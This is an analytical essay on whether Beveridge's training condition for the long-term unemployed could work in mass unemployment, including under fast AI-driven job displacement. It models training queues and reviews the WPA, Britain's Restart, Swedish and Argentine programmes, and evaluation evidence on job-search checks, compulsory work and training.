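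The number of people under a training condition also depends on whether job losses are temporary or permanent. In January 2026, 3.6 per cent of unemployed Americans on temporary layoff had been out of work for 27 weeks or more, compared with 27.1 per cent of those who had lost their jobs permanently (Bureau of Labor Statistics). A slump in which firms send workers home and later recall them would leave few people unemployed long enough to face a training condition, even if the unemployment rate rose steeply.

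The formula also assumes that unemployment is steady. When unemployment is changing, the share of long-term unemployed people can mislead. In November 2026 the American share reached 28.0 per cent, its highest since December 2021, while the unemployment rate fell to 4.03 per cent. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, explains that almost all of the past year's fall in unemployment was among people out of work for 14 weeks or less, so those who remained had longer spells on average. A sudden wave of job losses instead lowers the share at first, because it adds many new claimants. They reach a six-month condition only half a year later, so a government would at least have those months to prepare.

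Beveridge's phrase about "the million or the hundred thousand" also needs adjusting for the size of a country. The Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, in *美国长期失业人口达190万人 占失业人口28%* (2026), reported official figures showing that about 1.9 million of the 6.9 million unemployed Americans in November were long-term unemployed. They made up about 1.1 per cent of the labour force, and the same proportion of Beveridge's 18.4 million employees would be about 200,000. Not all of the 1.9 million would have qualified for benefit under his rules, but a low unemployment rate does not guarantee that few people would come under a training condition.

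### A queue for training

The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati has modelled what happens when displaced workers reach a training system faster than it can handle them. In the model of Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, the number of people who complete the move to a new job each year is

M = Z(1 − exp(−ρU/Z)).

U is the number of displaced workers still in the process, whether training, waiting or searching. Z is capacity, the largest number of people the system can carry through in a year. ρ is the rate at which each person would complete the process without crowding. It is set at 1.26 a year, or about nine and a half months for the average person, using American records of displaced workers who finished a training course and were in work some months later.

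Suppose a system can move 100,000 people a year into new jobs. If 1.5 million people are unemployed, 8,000 of them have been out of work for more than 26 weeks when the average spell of unemployment is 5 weeks, and 550,000 when it is 26 weeks. These two groups are the queues in the table below.

| People in the process (U) | Completions a year (M) | Average time to complete |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | about 9,600 | 10 months |
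| 100,000 | about 72,000 | 17 months |
| 550,000 | about 99,900 | 5½ years |

The times assume that the queue stays the same length and that nobody gives up. Adding 1,000 people would produce more than 1,000 extra completions a year when the system has 8,000 people and spare capacity, but about one extra completion a year when it has 550,000 people and is full.

The model does not include compulsion, but a training condition brings in people who would not have come by themselves. While there are spare places, they displace no one, but once the system is full, each of them delays someone who may have wanted the place. Officials could respond by requiring people to attend for less time. If everyone attended one day a week, 550,000 people would need only 110,000 places. This would keep the condition in name, and might make it harder to hold an undeclared job, but people would learn a new trade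 very slowly.

### What faster displacement does to the queue

Levy Yeyati uses the formula to test whether the speed of AI adoption matters when the eventual amount of automation stays the same. He assumes that AI will eventually take over 35 per cent of labour tasks, measured as the equivalent number of workers, and that a tenth of this has already happened. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level on a slow path and 4.4 years on a fast one. Both paths displace a little under a third of the workforce in total, but displacement peaks at about 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year on the slow path and 8.75 per cent on the fast one. In his main scenario, training capacity equals the slow path's peak.

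Workers in the queue leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability insurance or retiring, when this is worth more to them than continuing to wait for a job. On the slow path 8.0 per cent of displaced workers leave permanently, and on the fast path 26.0 per cent do. If capacity is half as large, these shares rise to 24.4 and 45.3 per cent.

The 8.0 per cent is an input to the model, whose settings were chosen to match the proportion of displaced workers who had left the labour force in an American survey of January 2024. That proportion ranged from 4 per cent of those aged 20 to 34 to 18 per cent of those aged 55 to 67. The estimate of how strongly people respond to worse prospects is based on a study of American benefit extensions after 2007. Ten more weeks of potential benefit lowered the monthly chance that a long-term unemployed person would leave the labour force by about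 half a percentage point, from 9.3 per cent. Later research also found little effect on how quickly people found jobs. This evidence mildly supports Beveridge's view that benefit should not stop after a fixed time, since longer benefit seems to have kept some people looking for work.

People who leave the labour force also leave the unemployment register, so fewer people would be subject to a training condition. Officials could mistake this drop for success, just as supporters of the Anomalies Regulations could have when married women stopped registering in 1932.

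Faster adoption also brings the productivity gain sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates how large that gain would have to be to cover the extra losses. Measured by market output, AI would have to raise labour productivity by a further 12.0 per cent by the time adoption is complete. Measured by welfare, the required gain is 7.2 per cent, because he values the time of people who have stopped working at 58 per cent of the earnings they lose. For comparison, he takes low and high estimates of about 4 and 9 per cent from work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The high estimate would justify the fast path on welfare but not on output, and the low estimate would not justify it on either measure unless capacity were greater.

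Rapid automation can look less harmful under a very poor training system than under a mediocre one. The welfare break-even is 3.4 per cent when training capacity is twice that of the main scenario and 9.0 per cent when it is half, but it falls to 7.6 per cent when capacity is a sixth. At a sixth, so many people give up even when automation is slow that speeding it up adds fewer losses.

He also estimates that one additional worker who loses a job at the peak of the slow path loses the equivalent of 1.22 years of average earnings and costs others in the queue a further 1.29 years by delaying them. If the job loss comes five years later, the cost to others is 0.46 years, partly because the queue has changed and partly because he discounts later losses. Employers do not pay this cost, so a firm may find it profitable to automate at the peak even when society would gain if it waited.

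### What the model takes for granted

The model's largest assumption is that every displaced worker who completes the process gets a job in a part of the economy that AI is not automating or that has already adopted it. If many workers move into these jobs, wages fall until employers hire them all. Under the wage formula in Levy Yeyati, wages in these jobs would end about 22 per cent below their starting level on the slow path. Workers in the model may also wait years for training before they get these jobs.

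The model therefore isolates the shortage of training places and does little to address Sydney Silverman's fear, expressed in 1946, that a general breakdown would leave no trade worth training people for. If jobs were also scarce, trained workers would compete for the same vacancies, and some would find work at others' expense. The paper mentions evidence of this displacement effect but leaves it out of the formula. With jobs scarce, its estimates of the harm from fast adoption would probably be too low, and more training capacity would do less good than it calculates.

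Nobody has measured an economy's capacity to re-employ displaced workers on this scale. In the main scenario, about 4.5 million displaced workers a year could move to new jobs in a labour force the size of America's today. The main federal training programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the first covers every route back to work and most people change jobs without a government course. But the gap is large enough to leave much doubt about how many workers could move each year.

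He also chose the shape of the formula himself. A different curve with the same ceiling gives a welfare break-even of 7.4 per cent, so the shape hardly matters. The amount of automation matters much more. If AI takes over 25 per cent of tasks, the break-even falls to 3.8 per cent, and if it takes over 45 per cent, it rises to 9.9 per cent. These numbers seem less secure than the direction of the result, which is that when capacity is fixed, the same job losses do more damage if they come close together.

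### When there are few jobs to offer

The offer-of-work test checks whether a claimant is willing to work by offering him a suitable job. If he refuses, the official has some evidence about his willingness to work, and if he accepts, he leaves the register. An official with no jobs to offer can't use the test to find out which claimants would accept one.

Suppose an exchange can offer a suitable job to half of its claimants each month. After six months, 98 per cent of the people still on the register will have had at least one offer. If the exchange can make offers to only one claimant in 20 each month, that share falls to 26 per cent, and at one in 100 it falls to 6 per cent.

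When jobs are scarce, six months of unemployment is also weaker evidence that a person does not want work. Take 1,000 new claimants, and assume for illustration that 50 of them do not want work and will stay on benefit as long as they can. The other 950 leave at the rates used earlier. If their spells average five weeks, only about five of them are left after 26 weeks, and the unwilling make up about 90 per cent of the remaining claimants. If their spells average a year, about 576 are left, and the unwilling make up only 8 per cent. With these longer spells, a condition designed to stop people settling into idleness would apply mostly to people who had not done so.

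The 50 are hypothetical, and in a real boom many of those still unemployed would be ill, disabled or living far from any job. Some evidence suggests that the second case was closer to the truth in the 1930s. Crafts argues that only a small minority of the long-term unemployed received benefits that were high relative to what they could earn, so most had a strong financial reason to take a job.

Officials can offer a claimant a place at a training centre instead of a job, and his response shows whether he will give up his time. But a man may refuse a camp in a remote forest and still want a job at home, as many of the young men interviewed in 1938 may have done. The substitute also fails when the centres are full. When jobs are scarce, officials rely more on training places, but the queue for those places is also at its longest.

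### Checking claims

When officials have no job or training place to offer a claimant, they have to judge whether the claimant is really looking for work, as they did in the 1920s. Each judgement takes time. A staff that can interview 180,000 people for 20 minutes every fortnight can give 550,000 people less than seven minutes each.

Hurried officials make more mistakes, but the number of mistakes would grow even if they kept up their standards. Suppose a check catches 80 per cent of unwilling claimants and wrongly fails 5 per cent of willing ones. Applied after 26 weeks to the 1,000 claimants in the example above, it catches 40 unwilling people whether spells are short or long. When spells are short, it wrongly fails fewer than one willing person on average. When spells average a year, it wrongly fails about 29. If haste doubles the error rate to 10 per cent, it wrongly fails about 58, more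 than the 40 unwilling people it catches. In practice, appeals under the "genuinely seeking work" test overturned about 15 per cent of refusals, and some wrongly refused claimants presumably never appealed.

Beveridge's budget left little room for this kind of work in a slump. In *The social security budget*, he allowed £18 million for administering all of social insurance in 1945, compared with the £14 million spent by the existing insurance services in 1938–39. He expected savings from combining the services to offset part of the effect of higher prices and wider coverage. Unemployment and training benefit came to £110 million, but the table of expenditure has no separate line for running the centres. He also noted that assistance was relatively expensive to administer. A government that ends insurance benefit after a fixed time therefore still has to pay for checks, because it must inquire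 into the means of the people it moves to assistance.

### What more money could change

More spending can create training places, as it did in Britain after the First World War, but this takes time. A slump also leaves idle buildings and skilled people that a government could use, and AI might do some of the teaching. Levy Yeyati estimates that doubling capacity cuts the loss that a worker displaced at the peak imposes on others from 1.29 to 0.31 years of earnings. Gradual expansion helps less. If capacity grows by 5 per cent a year, the welfare break-even for fast adoption falls only from 7.2 to 6.5 per cent. On the fast path, displacement peaks after a little over two years, when growth at that rate has added only about 12 per cent to capacity. A government that started expanding only after a queue had formed would miss most of the benefit.

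The government could hire more officials to check claims, since many suitable people would be looking for work. These officials could hold longer interviews and make fewer mistakes, but they still could not find out whether someone would have taken a job that nobody had offered. If nearly everyone they interviewed was willing to work, much of their effort would go into examining people who had done nothing wrong.

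Spending on centres and interviews creates no vacancies except jobs for instructors and officials. Spending on employment can create them if the state hires people directly, pays employers to hire them or raises demand across the economy. A state that offered public jobs to the long-term unemployed could apply the offer-of-work test again, provided the jobs were suitable and properly paid. But to test everyone at once, it would need a job for each person who might accept. With 1.5 million unemployed and average spells of a year, that could mean about 900,000 jobs, and a government able to provide them would have come close to satisfying Assumption C.

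## What have governments done with these conditions when millions were out of work?

The United States provided public jobs on this scale in the 1930s. President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Works Progress Administration (WPA) in 1935, and it employed more than three million people at its peak. He ordered it closed in December 1942, within weeks of the Beveridge Report. The WPA is the strongest counterexample to Beveridge's view that his condition would be impracticable for millions of people, though it never had to hire everyone who was out of work.

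### The Works Progress Administration

The WPA was the largest part of a federal Works Program that aimed to employ some 3.5 million destitute people. WPA's *The Works Program in Review* (1936) reports that the whole programme provided more than 3.8 million jobs in February 1936, over nine-tenths of them to people from the relief rolls. According to the agency's final report, WPA (1946), its own part grew from an average of about 220,000 workers in August 1935 to 3,019,000 six months later. Employment peaked at 3,335,000 in November 1938, or about 6 per cent of the American labour force. State relief offices had already examined most of the people the agency took on first, which gave it a head start.

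WPA projects cost about $13 billion over eight years, including $2.8 billion from the public bodies that sponsored them. That comes to about $78 for each month a person worked, of which the worker received an average of $54. The workers built or improved 651,000 miles of road and 125,110 buildings.

Hiring people so quickly caused problems. The final report admits to "confusion and waste" in early work relief and blames the lack of public works planned in advance. Most of the early jobs were for labourers, so many skilled workers told officials they were unskilled, hoping to improve their chances, and the agency wasted their skills. In Michigan, the agency went from fewer than 60,000 workers in January 1938 to nearly 200,000 by July. To handle the increase, officials in Detroit took applications in firehouses and looked only briefly at each applicant's finances.

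To get a WPA job, a person had to pass a means test, be fit for the work and register with the public employment service. Only one member of a family could hold one. A worker who refused a private job with the prevailing wage and reasonable conditions lost the WPA job for as long as the private one would have lasted, up to 90 days. This was an offer-of-work test, but it depended on private vacancies, which were scarce. The managers of the employment service also regarded WPA workers as already employed and concentrated on people with no work.

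Congress never gave the WPA enough money to employ everyone who qualified. In October 1935, a few months after it started, the agency announced that it would not take anyone certified as eligible after the end of that month, and this restriction lasted until the following July. The WPA employed about a third of the unemployed in 1936 and between 22 and 28 per cent in later years. Between 1938 and 1941, as many as 1.3 million people at a time were certified as eligible but had no WPA job. In 1939, after complaints that others should have a turn, Congress ordered the dismissal of most workers who had been on projects for more than 18 months. It also cut the budget, and WPA employment fell from 2,578,000 in June to 1,721,000 in September.

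The WPA had more willing applicants than jobs, so it seldom needed to compel anyone. It showed that a rich country can create three million jobs within a year if it has the money, but it did not test whether officials could make all the unemployed work in return for benefits, because there were no WPA jobs for most of them. The WPA report later recommended separating public jobs from relief altogether, so that people who wanted work would not have to prove they were destitute.

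### Britain in the 1980s

Britain had no training condition when mass unemployment returned. The number of unemployed passed 3 million in January 1982 and peaked at 3.4 million in 1986, according to *Making Britain Work Again* (Rieger 2018), a history based on the papers of the Prime Minister's office. In 1983 more than 40 per cent of the unemployed had been out of work for over a year, so Beveridge's condition would have covered well over a million people.

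Checks on claimants loosened at first. In 1981 the government cut the number of social security caseworkers to save money, and prosecutions for benefit fraud fell from 9,000 to 2,000 a year by 1985. Officials used a question on the claim form to check whether new claimants were available for work, and asked again when people signed on or when a doubt arose (Hansard, 1985). People already drawing benefit signed a declaration, according to *Mr Major's Written Parliamentary Answer on Benefits Claimants* (1986).

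In March 1986 the Conservative MP Ralph Howell asked what plans the government had for the work test recommended in the Beveridge Report. Hansard records that Ian Lang, a junior employment minister, replied that Beveridge's measures would need considerable resources and that he was not convinced they would be "either cost-effective or practicable". "Practicable" is close to Beveridge's own word, and more than a million people were long-term unemployed at the time. But Lang gave no estimate of the cost and did not say that the number of claimants was the obstacle, so his reply is better evidence of what ministers were willing to attempt than of what was possible.

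The government did pay for work and training. In 1981 it was spending £1 billion a year on measures against unemployment and promised another £500 million. The Youth Training Scheme took up to 360,000 school leavers a year. The Community Programme offered 130,000 to 300,000 temporary jobs a year to people out of work for more than six months. At its largest, it could have taken about a quarter of those unemployed for over a year.

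Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher wanted to go further and require claimants to do publicly funded work for their benefit, an American idea known as workfare. Her advisers warned in 1983 that the public would resist compulsion and that employers would not want unwilling workers. In 1986 one of them pointed out that workfare would make the state the "employer of last resort" for everyone on benefit. Rieger argues that this was the main objection, because a government committed to shrinking the state's role in the economy could not guarantee every claimant a job. The Employment Secretary, David Young, persuaded Thatcher to accept a cheaper plan, partly by stressing that it avoided any "open ended commitment to provide work for the unemployed".

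Young's plan, Restart, required the long-term unemployed to attend an interview at a jobcentre. By 1 July 1986 it was to run throughout Great Britain, and by the end of March 1987 it was to reach everyone unemployed for more than a year, according to Hansard's *Restart Programme*. The interviewer offered training, a place on the Community Programme, a £20 weekly supplement for taking a low-paid job, or a place in a Jobclub, where small groups got help with applications. A claimant who missed the interview or declined every option could lose benefit. From October the government extended the interviews to people unemployed for six months, the point when Beveridge's condition would normally have begun.

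By 9 October 1986 jobcentres had invited 522,668 people to interviews. Officials had made 10,842 decisions to stop benefit or contribution credits, about 2 per cent of the number invited. Of these decisions, 9,757 were for missing an interview without good cause, 1,029 for not being available for work, and 56 for refusing suitable employment (Hansard, 1986).

Britain could evidently call in hundreds of thousands of unemployed people for interviews. But nine-tenths of the penalties were for failing to attend, and only about one in 9,300 people invited lost benefit for refusing a job. The more likely reason is that interviewers had few jobs to offer, though perhaps few people refused. The government also didn't track what happened to people afterwards. A minister told an MP that there was "no means of knowing" how many people had found work through Restart in parts of Liverpool (Hansard, 1986).

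Ministers tightened the rules further as unemployment fell. Benefit offices introduced a stricter availability test between October 1986 and January 1987 (Hansard, 1986). By October 1988 unemployment had fallen to 2.1 million, and the government cited 700,000 unfilled vacancies in a typical month. The 1989 Social Security Bill required claimants to do "everything reasonable to find work" and, after 13 weeks, stopped them from turning down a job because of its pay. This brought back much of the "genuinely seeking work" test that Labour had abolished in 1930. Many of the vacancies were in London and the south-east, while many of the unemployed were former industrial workers in the north, Scotland and Wales.

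The Labour MP Frank Field agreed that unemployed people had a duty to look for work, but objected that the Bill placed no matching duty on the state to make sure work was available. Beveridge had linked the two duties. *Beveridge on idleness* (Whiteside, 2021) explains that he justified compulsory training on the grounds that full employment meant another job would always be available. In the 1980s Britain restored claimants' duties without restoring the state's commitment to full employment.

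### Sweden in the 1990s

Swedish unemployment rose from 1.6 per cent in 1990 to 8.2 per cent in 1993. The government responded by expanding the kinds of training and job programmes it had run for decades. In 1994 these programmes took in more than 5 per cent of the labour force, or over 200,000 people, and cost more than 3 per cent of GDP, according to Calmfors, Forslund and Hemström's *Does active labour market policy work?* (2002). Training, usually in courses of about six months, grew first. Subsidised jobs and work placements followed, including a scheme run largely by non-profit organisations for activities that nobody would otherwise have paid for.

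Swedish claimants had to accept a suitable job or programme place to keep their benefit, so officials with no job to offer could test willingness to work by offering a place. Unemployment insurance lasted 60 weeks for most workers, but anyone who took part in a programme qualified for a new period. *Swedish active labour market programmes in the 1990s* (Sianesi, 2001) notes that a person could therefore draw benefit indefinitely, until the government ended this in February 2001.

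This was close to Beveridge's proposal, since benefit had no final limit as long as the claimant attended. But attendance became compulsory much later than his six months, and the incentives were different. If officials refused a place to someone near the end of the 60 weeks, that person would lose their benefit, and there is ample evidence that officials placed people in programmes to prevent this. A course renewed benefit whether or not it was useful. Calmfors and colleagues concluded that programmes on such a scale were inefficient and that governments should not use them to renew benefit.

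Sweden could apply the condition so widely because people did not all have to attend at once. Sianesi argues that nearly everyone who stayed unemployed long enough entered a programme, and that most of those who never did had found a job first. At any one time, however, most of the unemployed were waiting for a place. In the 1970s and 1980s the programmes held 40 to 50 per cent of all people without regular work. They grew more slowly than unemployment in the 1990s, and by 2000 their share had fallen to about 30 per cent.

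Swedish employment offices removed people from the register if they missed an appointment and did not get in touch within a week. When researchers traced a sample of these people, about half had found a job. If the same was true in Britain, many of the 9,757 people who lost benefit for missing a Restart interview no longer needed it, but many others still did.

Sweden, like Britain, adopted a stricter rule after unemployment had fallen. In 2000, with unemployment down to about 4 per cent, it replaced the renewal rule with an "activity guarantee", under which people who were long-term unemployed, or likely to become so, would have a full-time activity until they found work or entered regular education.

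### Argentina in 2002

Argentina built the largest of these programmes relative to its size, with far less administrative machinery than Sweden. After the economy collapsed in 2001, unemployment rose above 20 per cent. In 2002 the government's Jefes y Jefas de Hogar Desocupados programme began paying 150 pesos a month to unemployed heads of household with children. In return, they were to spend at least 20 hours a week on community work, training or schooling. Within roughly a year, about two million people were enrolled, more than a tenth of the labour force, at a cost of about 1 per cent of GDP.

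The work requirement was partly a substitute for checks that officials could not make. Many Argentines worked informally and left no record, so the state could not easily tell who was unemployed, but someone with a full-time informal job would find it hard to give up 20 hours a week. Municipalities and community groups had to find and supervise the work, and they did so unevenly. Depending on where they lived, some people worked regularly for their payment and others did little or nothing. Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion, economists who evaluated the programme in 2004, found that many participants did not meet the formal rules and that some families who did were left out. The programme also drew in about as many people who would otherwise have been outside the labour force as people who would have been unemployed, so a payment meant for the unemployed had become a general offer of a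 low income.

### The pandemic of 2020 and 2021

In 2020 Britain and the United States suspended or relaxed their job-search rules for public health reasons. They had closed workplaces and told people to stay at home, and could not sensibly penalise claimants for obeying. Britain lifted its search and availability requirements for three months from 30 March. In the United States, a federal law passed that month allowed states to relax their rules and required them to do so to receive part of an emergency grant.

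The suspension also freed staff when they were badly needed. Weekly claims in the United States rose from 211,000 to 6.6 million, nearly ten times the previous record, according to *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore, 2026), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for stronger unemployment insurance. Almost every state's computer system crashed in April 2020. The $1 billion Congress had sent the states for administration was too little and came too late. Britain moved thousands of officials from other duties to processing claims.

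The American programmes eventually paid $850 billion to 53 million people. By May 2020 international criminal gangs were submitting fraudulentapplications, and some states stopped all payments while they worked out how to block the false claims. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, later estimated the fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion. In Britain, overpayments of Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age, rose from 9.4 per cent of spending in 2019–20 to 14.5 per cent in 2020–21.

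Little of this happened because search rules were missing. A gang using stolen identities could have claimed to be looking for work as easily as it claimed to be unemployed. The greater weaknesses were old computer systems and a new American programme for people, such as the self-employed, whom ordinary insurance did not cover. Paperwork also caused some improper payments. Evermore describes how several states asked claimants only once whether the pandemic had caused their unemployment, and learned months later that they should have asked about every week. They then had to ask everyone the programme had paid that year, and treat those who did not answer as overpaid, even if the question had never reached them.

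Britain began to restore its rules in July 2020, when the danger to health had eased but vacancies were still at roughly half their pre-pandemic level. This timing is the clearest sign that the government had not suspended the rules for lack of work. When vacancies reached a record in early 2022, it tightened the rules further, cutting the time claimants could limit their search to their usual kind of job from three months to four weeks.

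The American rules returned as both health and hiring improved, so it is harder to tell which improvement brought them back. In May 2021, after a disappointing employment report, the White House urged states to restore their search requirements in full. Several Republican governors were already ending the federal payments early, and the remaining programmes expired in September.

A suspension for lack of jobs would need a different test. It would have to continue while vacancies were scarce, even if it was safe to look for work, and might have to last for years. Beveridge would have given the Minister something like this power in a depression. None of the governments described here suspended its conditions because jobs were scarce, and Britain introduced Restart when unemployment was at its peak.

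### How many people could the condition have covered?

These programmes ran in countries of different sizes, so the last column of the table shows how many people each would have taken if it had covered the same share of the 18.4 million employees in Beveridge's plan.

| Programme | Unemployment at the time | Places at peak | Time to build up | Cost | Equivalent under Beveridge's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
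| WPA | Roughly 7.5 million in 1936 | 3.3 million | 6 months to reach 3 million | Wages of about 2% of GDP in the peak year | 1.1 million |
| Community Programme, Britain | 3.4 million | Up to 300,000 a year | About 4 years | Part of £1.5 billion a year for all schemes | 200,000 |
| Swedish programmes | About 8%, not counting participants | Over 200,000 | About 3 years | Over 3% of GDP | 900,000 |
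| Jefes y Jefas, Argentina | Over 20% | About 2 million | About 1 year | About 1% of GDP | Over 2 million |

All four would have taken at least 200,000 people, and two would have taken more than a million. If Beveridge meant that no state could organise work or training on that scale, he was wrong. He has a better case if he meant that no state could require it of everyone who had been unemployed for six months. The WPA turned away people who wanted to work, Britain interviewed far more people than it could place, and Argentina enforced its rule only in some towns. Sweden came nearest to requiring it of everyone, but only by letting people wait more than a year.

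The fastest programmes also offered the simplest work. The WPA employed three million people within six months, the length of Beveridge's unconditional period, but mainly in manual jobs, and relief offices had already vetted the workers. Beveridge's centres were also supposed to improve people's earning capacity, and nothing in the American or Argentine record suggests that a government could set up useful training for a million people as quickly.

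## Do the conditions help claimants find work when jobs are scarce?

A government might apply a condition to every claimant without getting any of them into a job. Interwar Britain had no comparison group to show what its training centres achieved. Since the 1980s, economists have run many studies comparing participants with similar people outside the programmes, often by drawing lots to decide who has to attend. The results differ considerably between job-search checks, compulsory work and training, so evidence about one is a poor guide to the others.

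*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) pooled 857 estimates from 207 evaluations of programmes for unemployed people, mostly in Europe and North America. The table gives the average change in participants' employment rate, in percentage points, compared with similar people who did not take part.

| Programme | Up to 1 year after it ends | 1 to 2 years | More than 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | +2.0 | +6.6 | +6.7 |
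| Job-search help, including monitoring and sanctions | +1.2 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| Subsidised jobs with private employers | +1.1 | +6.2 | +21.1 |
| Subsidised public jobs | +3.6 | −1.1 | +0.8 |

Some of these averages rest on few estimates. The 21.1 for private jobs comes from only 16 estimates. When Card and colleagues followed the same programmes over time, they found no such rise. They also found that studies counting exits from benefit or unemployment were more likely to report success than studies counting people in work. One likely reason is that some people stop claiming without finding a job.

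### Checking that claimants look for work

In 1989 the British government ran a trial of Restart, the compulsory interview it had introduced in 1986. It left a small random group of people out of the interview, which others had to attend after six months of unemployment. The economists Peter Dolton and Donal O'Neill found that people called to the interview left unemployment sooner. Five years later, the unemployment rate was about six percentage points lower among men who had been called than among men who had been left out, but women had no lasting gain. The interviewers offered advice and places on programmes as well as threatening to withdraw benefit, so the trial can't show which of these mattered. It also took place after three years of falling unemployment.

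An experiment in Washington State in 1986 and 1987 came closer to isolating the effect of the checks. Claimants there normally had to report which employers they had contacted. Researchers excused a randomly chosen group from reporting, and its members drew benefit for about three weeks longer. A later study of the claimants' earnings records found that people who had permanently lost their jobs returned to work three to six months sooner under the ordinary requirement.

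Penalties also get people into work sooner, but can leave them with lower incomes. Patrick Arni, Rafael Lalive and Jan van Ours studied what claimants in Switzerland did after an official warned them or cut their benefit. Both steps led more people to take jobs, but also led more to leave the labour force. Those who lost benefit went on to worse-paid jobs that ended sooner, and on balance a sanction reduced their income after unemployment. Because officials chose whom to penalise, this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial.

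Britain tightened its job-search rules for all claimants in 1996, when it introduced Jobseeker's Allowance. The economist Barbara Petrongolo compared people who became unemployed just after the change with those who became unemployed six months earlier. The later group were 2.5 to 3 per cent more likely to move to incapacity benefits and 4 to 5 per cent less likely to have any earnings in the following year. The stricter rules reduced the number of claimants but did not move more of them into work. Unemployment was already falling in 1996, so a shortage of jobs does not easily explain the result.

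Few studies directly compare how conditions work in strong and weak labour markets. In 2004 Belgium began sending long-term claimants a letter warning that officials would check their job search some months later. At first only people under 30 received it, which allowed Bart Cockx and Muriel Dejemeppe to compare claimants just below that age with those just above it. The letter moved people into work, though often into poorer jobs. In Wallonia, the less prosperous region, it had a smaller effect on employment, and some people, particularly women, moved to sickness benefits instead. The regions differ in more than their supply of jobs, but one would expect this pattern if warnings can only move people into work when there are vacancies.

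Card and colleagues found eight estimates for monitoring and sanctions, too few to analyse separately, so they grouped them with other help with job search. On average, the programmes in this group put one or two more people in work for every hundred who took part, which would make little difference in a slump.

### Who loses when others get help

Most evaluations compare people in a programme with people in the same area who are outside it. When vacancies are limited, this comparison can show a gain even if total employment has not changed, because participants can take jobs that others would have got. This is called the displacement effect. Suppose 100 people are competing for 20 jobs and officials help 50 of them. If 12 of the people with help and 8 of the others find work, the employment rates are 24 and 16 per cent. The programme seems to have raised employment by eight points, but employers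 would have filled the same 20 jobs without it.

*Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crepon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a French experiment that tested whether helping some jobseekers makes it harder for others to find work. The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets to offer a programme to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of its eligible jobseekers, then randomly chose who in each area would receive the offer. Private agencies provided intensive counselling and earned up to €2,100 for each person they placed in a lasting job. The nearly 30,000 jobseekers were aged 18 to 30, had at least a two-year degree and had been without stable work for at least six months.

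This design let the researchers compare jobseekers who were not offered counselling in areas with the programme with jobseekers in areas without it. According to J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, a summary by a network that specialises in randomised trials, jobseekers offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term employment after eight months than others in the same area. But jobseekers in those areas who were not offered counselling were 2.1 points less likely to have it than jobseekers in areas with no programme. Those offered counselling were therefore only about 0.4 points more likely to have long-term employment than jobseekers in areas with no programme, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In the most competitive job markets, the shortfall for people without counselling was 7.7 points. After twelve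 months, jobseekers offered counselling no longer had an advantage over others in their area.

In preliminary results, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) compared areas with weak and stronger labour markets. Among men in weak areas, taking part raised the chance of a lasting fixed-term job by 12.9 points, while living in a programme area without receiving counselling lowered it by 5.5. In stronger areas the figures were 9.1 and 1.7. By the usual comparison, then, the counselling looked more effective in weak areas, where it also did more harm to other jobseekers. The researchers found no such harm among women, and initially calculated that the programme had created about two jobs for every one it took from somebody else. In the published paper, however, they concluded that it had "very little net benefits".

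The experiment provides little evidence about compulsory counselling. Only 35 per cent of those offered counselling took it up, and about two-thirds of the sample were not drawing unemployment benefit, so officials had no benefit to withhold from them. Compulsory attendance would have put more people in competition for the same vacancies, which would probably have increased the displacement effect unless employers had responded by creating jobs.

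Cheung, Egebark and colleagues (2025) ran a similar two-level experiment in Sweden, reported in *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?* As in the study of French graduates, job-search help reduced unemployment among those who received it but left those who did not somewhat worse off. The gains came from officials referring people to vacancies, which helped them apply earlier for the most relevant jobs. In a slump there would be too few vacancies for these referrals, as there would be for the offer-of-work test.

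### Compulsory work

Work programmes have the worst record of getting people into ordinary jobs. Card and colleagues found 76 estimates for subsidised public employment, none from a randomised trial. In the second year after people left these programmes, only a quarter of the estimates showed a statistically clear gain in employment or another outcome. Participants have less time to search for jobs while they work on a project, and employers may give the experience little weight.

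Some American states tested compulsory work for mothers on welfare in the 1980s. In West Virginia, which then had one of the highest unemployment rates in the country, the research organisation MDRC randomly assigned women to a programme that required unpaid work in return for their payments. The programme did not raise their employment or earnings. The shortage of jobs may explain this, but MDRC also found little consistent effect from unpaid work in places with better labour markets.

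Public and subsidised jobs can also replace ordinary ones. Matz Dahlberg and Anders Forslund studied Swedish municipalities in the late 1980s and the 1990s and estimated that about 65 of every 100 subsidised jobs displaced regular employment. They found no such effect from training, perhaps because trainees were not doing work that an employer would otherwise have paid for.

All these studies measure whether people later hold a regular job. That measure would leave out the roads and buildings the WPA produced and the wages it paid to people who had no other work. Compulsory work may therefore be defensible in a long slump on other grounds, such as the value of what it produces or Beveridge's belief that complete idleness demoralises people. The evidence is mainly against the claim that it helps people return to ordinary employment.

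### Training in a slump

People on a training course usually stop looking for work, so they fall behind at first, then catch up with and overtake others if they have learned something useful. The evidence gives some support to Beveridge's choice of whom to train. Across all types of programme, people whom the studies classed as long-term unemployed gained 13.0 points in the second year, compared with 4.3 for ordinary recipients of unemployment insurance, and they did relatively well from training. Card and colleagues found no advantage in programmes lasting more than nine months.

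They also found that programmes tended to do better when the economy was weak. In the four countries with the most estimates (Denmark, France, Germany and the United States), programmes raised employment by about ten percentage points more when growth was three points slower. This counts against reading Beveridge's concession to mean that training is useless once unemployment is high, which was closer to Sydney Silverman's view.

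This finding is uncertain. Of the 200 estimates from those four countries, 147 are German, and the pattern comes mainly from programmes that began during Germany's slow growth in the early 2000s. Across all countries, the link with growth is only marginally significant, and the link with the unemployment rate is weaker. Card and colleagues suggest that a slump may change who enrols or what the programmes offer. If the people who lose their jobs and join a course in a slump are more employable, the course will appear more effective even if it hasn't improved. Like most evaluations, these also leave out the displacement effect.

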